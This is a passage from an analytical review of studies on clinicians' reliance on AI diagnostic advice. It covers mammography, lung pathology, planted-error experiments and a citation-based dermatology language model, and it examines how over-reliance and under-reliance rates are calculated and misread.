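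With q near 45%, radiologists using the AI could be more accurate than either alone, and they were. They judged 92% of images correctly, compared with 85% for radiologists alone and 82% for the AI. The same bounds imply that they adopted at least 60% of the correct advice that contradicted them and gave up at most 16% of their correct answers. Some of that switching is noise, because they also changed their answers on about 13 images where the AI had agreed with them. Radiologists always used the AI in the second round, so practice may also have improved their accuracy.

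### When half the patients are ill

Researchers often use test sets with a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see, so that radiologists don't have to read thousands of normal images to reach a few cancers. This enrichment changes q whenever the AI and the radiologist tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

In the Singapore study, the AI flagged cancer more readily than the radiologists did, so it missed fewer cancers but wrongly flagged more women without cancer. When it disagreed with consultants, it was right in 157 of 223 cases (70%) among women with cancer and 17 of 96 (18%) among women without. The published figure of 55% combines the two groups, so it depends on the share of women with cancer the researchers chose to include.

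If 6 in every 1,000 women had cancer, a plausible rate for a screening programme, and error rates were the same as in the study, q would drop to about 18% for consultants, 23% for senior residents and 25% for junior residents. These figures are not forecasts, because a screening service would probably set the software to raise fewer alarms, but they show that the 55% is a poor guide to results in a screening clinic.

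An AI with a low q can also find more cancers than a consultant. On the same assumptions, in 100,000 women the AI would catch about 94 cancers that a consultant missed, and the consultant would catch about 40 that the AI missed. The AI would also raise thousands of false alarms, and these would keep q low because it counts an unnecessary recall as heavily as a missed cancer.

Whether the AI or the human readers miss more cancers can also differ between systems. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, another mammography study, included 15 cancers that its AI had missed and 11 that human readers had missed. These 26 cases were chosen for closer study, so they give no reliable rate, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the Singapore result.

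### Disagreements left over after the advice

Five of the table's seven rows, including all three from Singapore, come from radiologists who could already see the AI's answer. Goh and colleagues don't label their counts as coming from the assisted round, but only the assisted accuracies fit them. The AI's outputs were the same for every group of radiologists, so it must have missed the same cancers in each comparison. The assisted accuracies give 51 missed cancers every time, whereas the unassisted accuracies give a number that changes from group to group.

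The remaining disagreements exclude cases where radiologists switched to the AI's answer. If radiologists accept correct advice more readily than wrong advice, q, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, will be lower after they see the advice than before. At the switching rates in the pooled experiments, q would fall from 62% to 57%. In Singapore, senior residents were right only 76% of the time without the AI, so q was probably above 63% before they saw its output.

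The filter may matter most in the lung study, because the senior reviewer saw only advice that a colleague had already rejected or ignored. The 18 radiologists could see the AI's findings when they wrote their reports. If the software marked a real nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist could add it to the report, and the scan would count as an agreement on that nodule.

In Budapest, nobody recorded when radiologists opened the AI's output, so the 144 discrepancies include both deliberate overrulings and cases where the radiologist never looked at it. The rise in q from 45% to 53% between the two periods could be due to chance. The software's own accuracy also rose, from 90.7% to 94.1%, either because the February X-rays were easier for it or because the reference diagnoses were more biased towards its output. Gurabi and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the software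 worked better in routine use, but its standalone output can't depend on whether a radiologist reads it.

### Whether a radiologist favours the radiologist

An adjudicator who is also a radiologist might side with a colleague out of habit or shared training. This concern is greatest for the lung study, whose reviewer saw the report and the AI's output together, knew which was which, and had no biopsy or follow-up to go by. Some of the disputes also had no clear answer. The AI measured one hazy nodule at 8 mm and the report gave 5 mm, and the reviewer could only offer another opinion on where its blurred edge lay.

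The scoring was also strict, counting a scan as discrepant if the two differed on the number, size, type or location of nodules. The software therefore had more chances to be wrong on a scan with several nodules. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues reserve their most serious category for "actionable" nodules, generally at least 6 mm if solid, but their published examples in that category include missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

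The Budapest result counts against a general bias against AI. There too, a radiologist ruled on the discrepancies, and sided with the AI in slightly more than half of those from February. The lung reviewer was instead looking for errors in an existing report, which makes the report the default answer. Still, deference to the report is unlikely to explain the whole lung result. If the AI had been right in one discrepant scan out of ten, a specialist with 21 years of experience would have wrongly rejected more than 50 correct readings. The software was probably poor at this task, and the method probably made it look worse than it was.

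A reference standard can unintentionally favour readers who share its conventions. In the brittle-bone study, 166 of the 206 reference fractures were already healing. Pauling and colleagues discussed beforehand with the seven radiologists what should count as a healing fracture, but nobody could do this with the software. Some of the fractures it "missed" may therefore reflect different criteria for what to mark.

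Even a careful radiologist is an imperfect reference. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a study of neck fractures on CT, the first two radiologists disagreed on 25 of roughly 325 scans. Against the final reference, one was right on 12 of those scans, the other on 13 and the AI on 15. If either radiologist had been the sole reference, about 4% of all scans would have had a wrong or undecided label, mostly hard cases where an AI and a radiologist are likely to differ.

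Biopsies avoid this problem, but doctors order them only when something looks suspicious. Goh and colleagues left out cancers confirmed more than three months after the mammogram, and they list all but two of the remaining 250 in categories that mean suspicious or worse. Their set therefore excluded any cancer that the hospital overlooked and found a year later, which is where an AI would have helped most.

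A more accurate type of scan can be used to check a reference diagnosis based on radiologists' reports. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* compared software with written X-ray reports, then used CT scans from the same visit to check 11 cases where the software had flagged a fracture that the report didn't mention. Such a check can reveal fractures that the radiologist missed but not those that the software missed, so on its own it would bias the comparison towards the AI.

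### Errors that both sides share

Checking only the disagreements saves a lot of work. It doesn't distort q, because q leaves out the cases that both sides got wrong, but it does distort the measured accuracy of each side.

Every woman in the Singapore data had a reference diagnosis, whether or not the readings differed, so the errors that the consultants and the AI shared can be counted. Both were wrong in 151 of 2,000 readings, and 138 of those were missed cancers. If Goh and colleagues had checked only the disagreements and accepted every agreement as correct, they would have missed half of the AI's errors and put its accuracy at 93% instead of 85%, and the consultants' at 91% instead of 84%.

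If the consultants' and the AI's errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 48 readings, a third of the actual number. Some cancers are hard for everyone to see, and the AI's output may also have reassured the consultants who had it.

The Budapest figures hint at the same problem. In November, the radiologists and the AI shared 8 errors, almost exactly the number expected by chance. In February they shared none, since the AI's 68 errors and the radiologists' 76 add up to the 144 discrepancies. Chance would have produced four or five shared errors, and access to the software should, if anything, have increased the number. Gurabi and colleagues had their expert set a diagnosis for every case but gave the discrepancies a further review. If the expert, on the first pass, too readily accepted answers that the radiologists and the AI agreed on, that would explain why February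 had no shared errors. It would not change the 76 to 68 split, but it would make both look slightly more accurate than they were.

### When the AI is almost never wrong

A very accurate AI seldom contradicts a correct reader, which makes over-reliance hard to measure. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from digitised tissue slides. One task was to decide whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. Each pathologist read every case with and without the AI's answer, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The reference was the final diagnosis, supported where necessary by special stains and other clinical evidence.

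The pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI alone was right in 97.7%. The published counts for the 5,264 pairs of readings are as follows.

| Pathologist without AI | AI | Pairs | Pathologist with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 right, 20 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 right, 324 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 right, 12 wrong |
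| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 right, 82 wrong |

The AI was right in 797 of 831 decisive disagreements (q = 96%). Pathologists adopted its correct advice 59% of the time. Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, with 324 cases compared with 12.

Guo and colleagues call those 12 readings, 0.2% of the total, strict harm, meaning that the pathologist was correct without the AI, received a wrong suggestion, and then gave a final diagnosis that matched it. They also report that pathologists adopted the AI's answer in 93 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, or 77.5%. But in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many people the AI misled. In another 20 readings, pathologists were correct without the AI but wrong with it even though the AI was right, which is ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same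 slide.

The over-reliance rate of 35% (12 out of 34) is based on very little data. All eight pathologists saw the same AI answers, so the 120 wrong suggestions came from just 15 cases. If the pathologists had been as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they would have been right in about 100 of the 120 readings. They were right in only 34, because the cases the AI got wrong were mostly ones they got wrong too. Even ignoring the repetition of cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a fifth and a half.

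The low harm figure therefore depends mainly on the AI's accuracy, and the trial took place at a hospital that had supplied some of the AI's training data. At two other hospitals, the model was noticeably worse at telling primary lung tumours from metastases in surgical specimens. Where the AI errs more often, pathologists who defer to it at the same rate will lose more correct diagnoses. In this trial, the AI wrongly contradicted each pathologist's correct diagnosis only about four times in 658 cases. Collecting ten times as many such disagreements would take more than 50,000 assisted readings, so some experimenters deliberately insert wrong suggestions instead.

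## Clinicians given deliberately wrong suggestions

The first counts of clinicians misled by a computer came from programs whose errors were unplanned. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested two diagnostic programs on 216 internists, residents and medical students between 1995 and 1998. A user typed in a patient's findings and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with a program, and listed possible diagnoses each time. One participant's data went missing, leaving 1,935 cases.

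| | Right diagnosis listed after | Not listed after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |

Participants gained a correct diagnosis in 232 cases (12%) and lost a correct one in 117 cases (6%). People still cite the 6% as the rate at which computers mislead clinicians.

### What the 6% is a share of

Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites the 6% from Friedman and colleagues and lists later studies that found 7%, 8% and 11%. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article for patient-safety staff, restates these figures as clinicians overriding their own correct decisions 6% to 11% "of the time", and credits this to a 2012 paper by Goddard and two colleagues.

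Participants lost the correct diagnosis in 15% of the 764 cases in which it was on their first list. The 6% figure is lower because it is a share of all cases, including the 1,171 in which the participant had no correct diagnosis to lose.

Even the 15% is not an over-reliance rate, because the counts don't show whether the program was wrong in those cases. Some participants may have dropped a diagnosis that the program also listed, or changed their minds on a second look. If the programs had been wrong in half of the 764 cases, and all 117 losses had occurred in that half, wrong advice would have displaced a correct diagnosis 31% of the time. The same data can therefore support 6%, 15% or about 31%, depending on the denominator and on which cases the programs got wrong.

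### Why experimenters plant errors

Goddard wanted to measure that missing quantity for general practitioners (GPs) choosing a drug. She considered watching GPs use a real system but built a simulated one instead, partly because nobody knew how often real systems were wrong, so she couldn't work out how many surgeries she would need.

The GPs read 20 invented cases and typed a prescription for each, with a confidence rating. They then saw the system's advice, which was right in 14 cases and deliberately wrong in six, and could change their answer. A system that was right 95% of the time would have given each GP wrong advice in only about one of the 20 cases. If the GP's first answer to that case was also wrong, it couldn't have tested whether they would stick to a correct answer. After seeing the wrong advice, GPs switched from correct to incorrect prescriptions a statistically significant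 number of times.

When experimenters plant errors, they choose which cases have wrong advice, how many there are and who sees them. If clinicians record an answer before seeing the advice, the study can measure relative self-reliance (RSR). If the advice is randomly assigned, the study can also show that it caused the mistakes. It can't show how often a real system errs, how often the AI is right in disagreements (q), or whether clinicians would be better off with the system than without it, because all three depend on which cases have wrong advice and how many, and the experimenters chose both.

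The error rate may also affect behaviour. Goddard set the system's reliability at 70% because an aviation study had suggested that below this level people become more vigilant and stop making the errors she wanted to observe. She also left out easy cases, because GPs would have spotted the bad advice and might have become suspicious of the rest.

### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

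| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment did not measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost because of wrong advice, since they never read the mammograms without a suggestion and recorded no first answer. The table compares accuracy on some mammograms that came with right suggestions and on others that came with wrong ones. Reviews usually describe the difference as a fall, for example from 80% to 20%, which suggests that wrong advice took away 60 points. But part of the gap is help from the right suggestions, and part could be a difference in difficulty between the two groups of images.

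How much of the gap is over-reliance depends on how well the radiologists would have done alone. Assume that wrong suggestions never led anyone to the right category. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly by themselves, they gave up three quarters of their correct answers. If they would have rated 50% correctly, they gave up 60%, and if only 30%, about a third. The very experienced group gave up 45% if they would have been right 82% of the time alone, and 24% if 60% of the time. Experience clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain in every group.

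BI-RADS has several categories, so an answer one category off can count as an error even when the difference matters little to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, grouped the categories into benign, intermediate and malignant before scoring accuracy, so disagreements within a group did not count as errors. But it too counted any match with the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have given the same answer alone.

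The first ten suggestions were all correct to give the radiologists a reason to trust an unfamiliar system, as they would have with a product they used every day and had seen get many cases right. But this also misled them about the system's accuracy. It was right 70% of the time from then on, and a system that accurate has only a 3% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, compared with 60% for a system that is right 95% of the time. Any radiologist who recognised the ten suggestions as correct had good evidence that the system was far more accurate than it turned out to be, and some of their later deference was a reasonable response to that evidence.

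The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow suggestions that were too high. In a clinic, such errors lead to unnecessary follow-up and biopsies. The finding is less informative about the risk that a radiologist will dismiss a cancer because of a falsely reassuring suggestion.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Other studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

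The very experienced readers' score did not change, which is striking compared with the mammography results, though it rests on 30 readings of each kind. The result for inexperienced readers is large enough to confirm that false alarms can change many judgments. That result probably overstates the number of wrong diagnoses, because readers used a graded scale, and someone who moved from "unremarkable" to the next point up might still have reported no aneurysm.

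An AI system can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical AI, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) dropped from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic.

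Goddard's thesis also pools four older randomised trials in which only some participants had automated support. When the advice was wrong, participants with support made the mistake it recommended 231 times out of 427 (54%), while those without support made the same mistake 172 times out of 407 (42%). The bad advice therefore added 12 percentage points. A study without the unsupported group would have put the effect at 54% if it counted every match with bad advice as automation bias.

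Whether advice is wrong may matter more than where it comes from. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about as much with either label.

### Physicians trained in AI literacy

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* that tested the effect of planted errors in advice from a large language model. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. One group received unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases.

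*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that physicians who received the altered suggestions lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. If that is an average over all six cases, and accuracy on the three unaltered cases did not change, the loss on the altered cases was 28 to 36 points. Consulting the model was optional, so the loss may have been larger still among physicians who read a wrong suggestion.

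This trial is stronger evidence than the mammography experiment because both groups solved the same cases and who saw the errors was decided at random. But it compares wrong advice with mostly right advice, so physicians in the altered group lost the benefit of a correct suggestion as well as receiving a harmful one.

An earlier trial in Sánchez's review gives a rough idea of how large that benefit might have been. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. If unaltered advice helped Qazi's physicians as little, most of their loss was harm from the wrong suggestions. However, the two trials used different cases, physicians and scoring, and the earlier trial's results were consistent with a benefit of up to 8 points.

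The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong suggestions. Some readers take it to show that training doesn't work, but Sánchez points out that it cannot show this, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have lost 15 points or 40.

### A weak AI's own mistakes

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI's real errors instead of invented ones. The AI had performed well on its own test set, but it was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. It made some of its errors with high confidence, including a wrong diagnosis at 99.3% confidence for an examination with an abnormality.

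Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three of the examinations at random. They first judged each image unaided, then judged it again with a heatmap showing which areas had influenced the AI. After that, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination and gave a final answer.

| | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
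| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Students gained about as much as qualified radiographers from correct feedback but lost more than twice as much from wrong feedback. They also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33% against 19%). This is consistent with students being worse at telling correct feedback from wrong feedback, not just more willing to accept advice.

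The evidence for the losses is much weaker than the evidence for the gains. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement when the AI was right but no significant decline when it was wrong, and the losses come from only nine examinations. The published counts for the two groups also don't quite add up to the totals, so the exact sizes of the gains and losses deserve little weight.

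The before-and-after comparison is also flawed because the starting accuracy is for single images and the final accuracy is for whole examinations with two or more images. Seeing every view may improve accuracy even without an AI, in which case the study overstates the benefit of correct advice and understates the harm of wrong advice. Participants judged the complete set of images before they saw the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis.

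The last column, calculated from the published figures, divides the loss of accuracy by the accuracy without AI so that the studies with unaided readings can be compared. This equals the over-reliance rate if no clinician changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing wrong advice.

| Readers and error | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI | Share of right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
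| Inexperienced, false aneurysm marked | 63% | 23% | 63% |
| Moderately experienced, same | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Very experienced, same | 63% | 63% | 0% |
| NHS readers, cancer not marked | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Goddard's four pooled trials | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Student radiographers, wrong diagnosis | 59% | 49% | 16% |
| Qualified radiographers, same | 69% | 64% | 6% |

The 20% from Goddard's trials matches the rate at which people gave up correct answers in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled. The much higher figures come from small studies, but also from hard visual searches, where the presence or absence of an AI's mark directs attention toward or away from a place.

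### How far planted errors distort the picture

Sánchez objects that the mammography experiment's 30% error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect is in routine screening. None of these studies gave the same clinicians both planted and natural errors, so nobody has directly measured the distortion that planting errors causes. Parts of it can be calculated from a study with natural errors.

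In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. Without its help, the pathologists were right in only 28% of those readings, compared with 83% of all readings. When the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, the pathologist abandoned it 35% of the time.

Suppose an experimenter had planted errors in 30% of readings, chosen at random, and the pathologists still gave way 35% of the time. Two things would change:

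- Wrong advice would be about 13 times as common.
- Each piece of wrong advice would be about three times as likely to spoil an answer, because the pathologist would usually have had a correct one to lose.

Together, these would raise the share of spoiled diagnoses from 0.2% of readings to almost 9%, nearly 40 times the natural figure, even if the pathologists responded to contradictions in the same way. The total harm in such an experiment could therefore be more than ten times what a clinic would see. Correcting for this is simple if we know the real system's error rate and how often clinicians would be right on the cases it gets wrong.

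People and AI don't always tend to err on the same cases. Rainey's participants were right 62% of the time on the images where their AI failed and 49% of the time on those where it succeeded. Because that AI's natural errors fell on images that people more often got right, wrong advice could change more correct answers, and planting errors at random would have made the harm look smaller.

It is harder to know whether clinicians would still give way 35% of the time. People who meet frequent errors may become wary. In Rainey's study, trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 over three examinations, among both students and qualified radiographers. Clinicians who see an error once a month may be less prepared for it than participants who see one in every three cases. On that reasoning, planted-error experiments exaggerate the total harm but may underestimate how often a clinician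 gives way to a single wrong suggestion. Planting errors in ordinary cases could also make people give way less often, since they probably defend an answer better when the case is clear.

The plausibility of the planted errors could bias the result in either direction. Experimenters testing vigilance may write unusually tempting mistakes, or crude ones that no working system would make. Real AI errors are not necessarily easier to catch. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model's confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one, and the AI in Rainey's study assigned near certainty to an answer that missed an abnormality.

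## Dermatologists advised by a language model that cites sources

Doctors are more likely to catch a language model's confident mistake if they can check its answer against a source. Retrieval-augmented models allow this because they search a collection of documents before answering and cite the passages they used. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with such answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The experimenters did not plant the model's errors, and every doctor gave a first answer.

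The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. If it rates the evidence it has found as insufficient, it rewords its query and tries again, for up to three rounds. A language model then reads the ten most relevant passages, picks one of the answer options and, as its only explanation, lists the passages it relied on.

The 46 participants came from 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from collections of medical exam questions, which makes 736 decisions. For each question, the doctor first chose an answer, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer. The doctor could then keep or change the first answer. During the session, participants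 did not find out which answers were right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors did better with CORA, eight did equally well and one did worse.

### The four outcomes

Chanda and colleagues report how many answers changed for the better and for the worse, and how many cases they used to calculate their reliance rates. Together, these figures are enough to reconstruct the full table.

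| First answer | CORA | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisive disagreements (q = 78%). The doctors adopted its correct advice in 110 of those 171 cases (RAIR = 64.3%) and kept their own correct answers in 31 of the other 48 (RSR = 64.6%).

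Doctors rejected correct advice that contradicted them in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The two errors were about equally likely when each was possible, but doctors rejected correct advice more often overall because they had more chances to do so.

In the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, people rejected 66% of correct advice and gave up 20% of their correct answers. The dermatologists were less reluctant to switch and better at telling good advice from bad. In the signal detection model, their discrimination (d′) was 0.74, compared with 0.43 in the pool, and their response bias (c) was almost exactly zero, compared with 0.63. This is possibly because they had to examine every cited passage before giving a final answer. A busy doctor using a similar tool at work could skip that step.

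The paper counts 23 answers that changed from right to wrong, but the table's third row includes only 17 of them. In the other six cases, CORA had given the same correct answer as the doctor, who changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues don't discuss these cases. The changes may be ordinary inconsistency, as in the clinical studies above, or a cited passage may have suggested another option. Counting all 23 as over-reliance would overstate over-reliance by about a third.

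Because every doctor answered alone first and with CORA second, some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. But in the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong (the bottom row), the doctor never reached the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions were probably harder, and CORA's wrong advice may have kept doctors from correcting themselves, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that most of the 110 corrections came from CORA's answer or the passages it displayed. The passages alone might have been enough for some of them, but no group of doctors read the guidelines without the AI to test this.

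CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points more than the doctors achieved with its help. The doctors correctly overruled it 31 times but ended up wrong 67 times when it was right. At their rates of switching, they could have beaten CORA only if q had been below about 64%.

### Answers that seemed to have support

In decisive disagreements, doctors switched to CORA's answer 75% of the time when they rated at least one passage as supporting it, and 25% of the time when they rated none as supporting it.

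| Doctor found a supporting passage | CORA right | Correct advice adopted (RAIR) | CORA wrong | Correct answer kept (RSR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 121 | 93 (76.9%) | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| No | 50 | 17 (34.0%) | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |

In 15 of the 17 cases of over-reliance, the doctor saw support for a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and it may then make a wrong answer look verified.

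When doctors saw no support for CORA's advice, they rejected 92% of the wrong advice (bottom row) but also 66% of the correct advice, so the 92% is weak evidence of good judgment. CORA was right in 50 of these 75 disagreements. Perceived support mostly changed how willing doctors were to switch at all. The response bias was 0.91 without it, a strong reluctance to accept advice, and −0.56 with it, a clear readiness to do so.

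The ratings were informative, since q was 84% when the doctor found a supporting passage and 67% when the doctor found none. If each doctor had switched to CORA's answer whenever a passage seemed to support it, and otherwise kept the first answer, they would have been right in 146 of the 219 disagreements, compared with the actual 141. Always siding with CORA would have given 171. For these questions, finding no supporting passage was a reason to be more careful, but on average not a good enough reason to overrule CORA.

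### Why the citations may not be the cause

The experiment can't establish that perceived support made doctors more likely to adopt correct advice, though the abstract says it "increased" adoption. The experiment didn't randomly assign convincing passages to answers. The doctors decided what counted as support, after they had committed to an answer and seen CORA's.

A doctor whom CORA had partly persuaded might read a passage generously, while one who was sure of the first answer might read the same passage with suspicion. The rating would then result from the doctor's change of mind. The researchers told participants to judge the passages separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. This probably helped, but doctors' agreement on individual passages was only low to moderate, so their beliefs about the answer could still have affected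 the ratings considerably.

The questions could also differ in difficulty. A wrong answer that cites relevant passages is likely to be close to correct and to concern a difficult question, where doctors might accept a wrong answer more readily even without citations. The raw rates are not adjusted for this.

Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. Those participants weren't experts, and stating trust in an answer is different from giving up a diagnosis because of it. To test the effect on doctors, researchers would have to take both correct and incorrect answers and randomly assign each one passages that support it, passages that are merely relevant, or no passages. Every doctor in the CORA study saw citations, so the study can't show whether citations made over-reliance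 more or less common overall.

### Few wrong answers and an older model

The fall in RSR from 92% to 35% is based on 25 decisions without perceived support and 23 with it. The 95% intervals, 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%, are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. If one more doctor who perceived no support had switched to wrong advice, d′ for that group would have dropped from 0.99 to 0.76.

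These intervals are probably too narrow, because they account for differences between doctors but not between questions. Three doctors answered each of 192 questions, and the published percentages imply that CORA was wrong on 24 of them. Of the 92 decisions in which a doctor saw a wrong answer, 72 came from those 24 questions, so a few unusually misleading passages could have produced much of the effect.

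The exam's answer key may be out of date, and a doctor who switched answers to follow a newer guideline would then count as over-reliant. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, but that assumes the key is right. The most worrying cell contains 15 cases, so even two or three questions with outdated answers would matter.

CORA's accuracy in the study is also specific to the questions and model used. The researchers included only questions for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient, about 45% of their collection. They generated the answers with Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run without sending patient data elsewhere. Better models were available. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93.0% of the larger set of exam questions correctly. On written-answer questions from recent case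 reports, GPT-5 scored 80.5% and Llama-4 Scout 62.2%.

If the study's AI had been wrong 7% of the time instead of 12.5%, and its errors had fallen on similar questions, it would have contradicted about 27 correct answers instead of 48. At the same RSR, the doctors would have given up about ten of them. But a stronger model might cite more convincing passages in support of its remaining mistakes, and RSR would then change.

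### Doctors who write out a diagnosis

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to see who is right, but a doctor usually has to come up with the possible answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and suggested next steps. Two graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the AI.

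The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to work as a partner. It was supposed to analyse the case independently, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and comment on each diagnosis. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other group first answered alone, using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise those answers.

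In the group that answered first, the average score rose from 75% to 82% after the doctors saw the AI. The group that saw the AI first averaged 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI, but that is a median, so comparing it with the doctors' averages exaggerates the gap. The differences between the AI alone and the assisted doctors were not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 responses.

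Everett and colleagues also counted how often doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose or fell after they saw the AI's opinion. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases.) Eleven of the 12 declines were one point out of four. In 61 cases the doctor already had full marks, so scores rose in about 60% of the cases where they could.

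That is close to the 64% RAIR in the CORA study, but the measures differ because Everett and colleagues didn't record whether the AI's advice was right each time a doctor changed an answer. A score could have risen because the doctor thought again, and one of the 12 declines could have followed good advice that the doctor misunderstood.

The design also made the AI less independent. In the group where doctors answered first, the AI received the doctor's answers with the case and was instructed to disregard them in its own analysis, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases from the group that saw the AI's answers first. If the AI copies a doctor's mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt the doctor to correct it, and the case isn't counted as under-reliance.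 CORA's answers could not be influenced in this way, because the researchers had generated them before the doctors took part.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration, because ordinary GPT-4 had brought no significant benefit in the earlier trial with 50 physicians on the same cases. But no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4. The new participants also had more experience with generative AI, and 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The tailoring may well have helped, but we can't tell from the two trials by how much.

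### Whether doctors do better than the model alone

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, used 82 difficult hormone-related cases to test a model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis, saw the model's output and diagnosed the case again. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. These percentages are lower than their RAIR would be, because they include cases where the model was also wrong.

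| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% (other group) | 85% | 87% |
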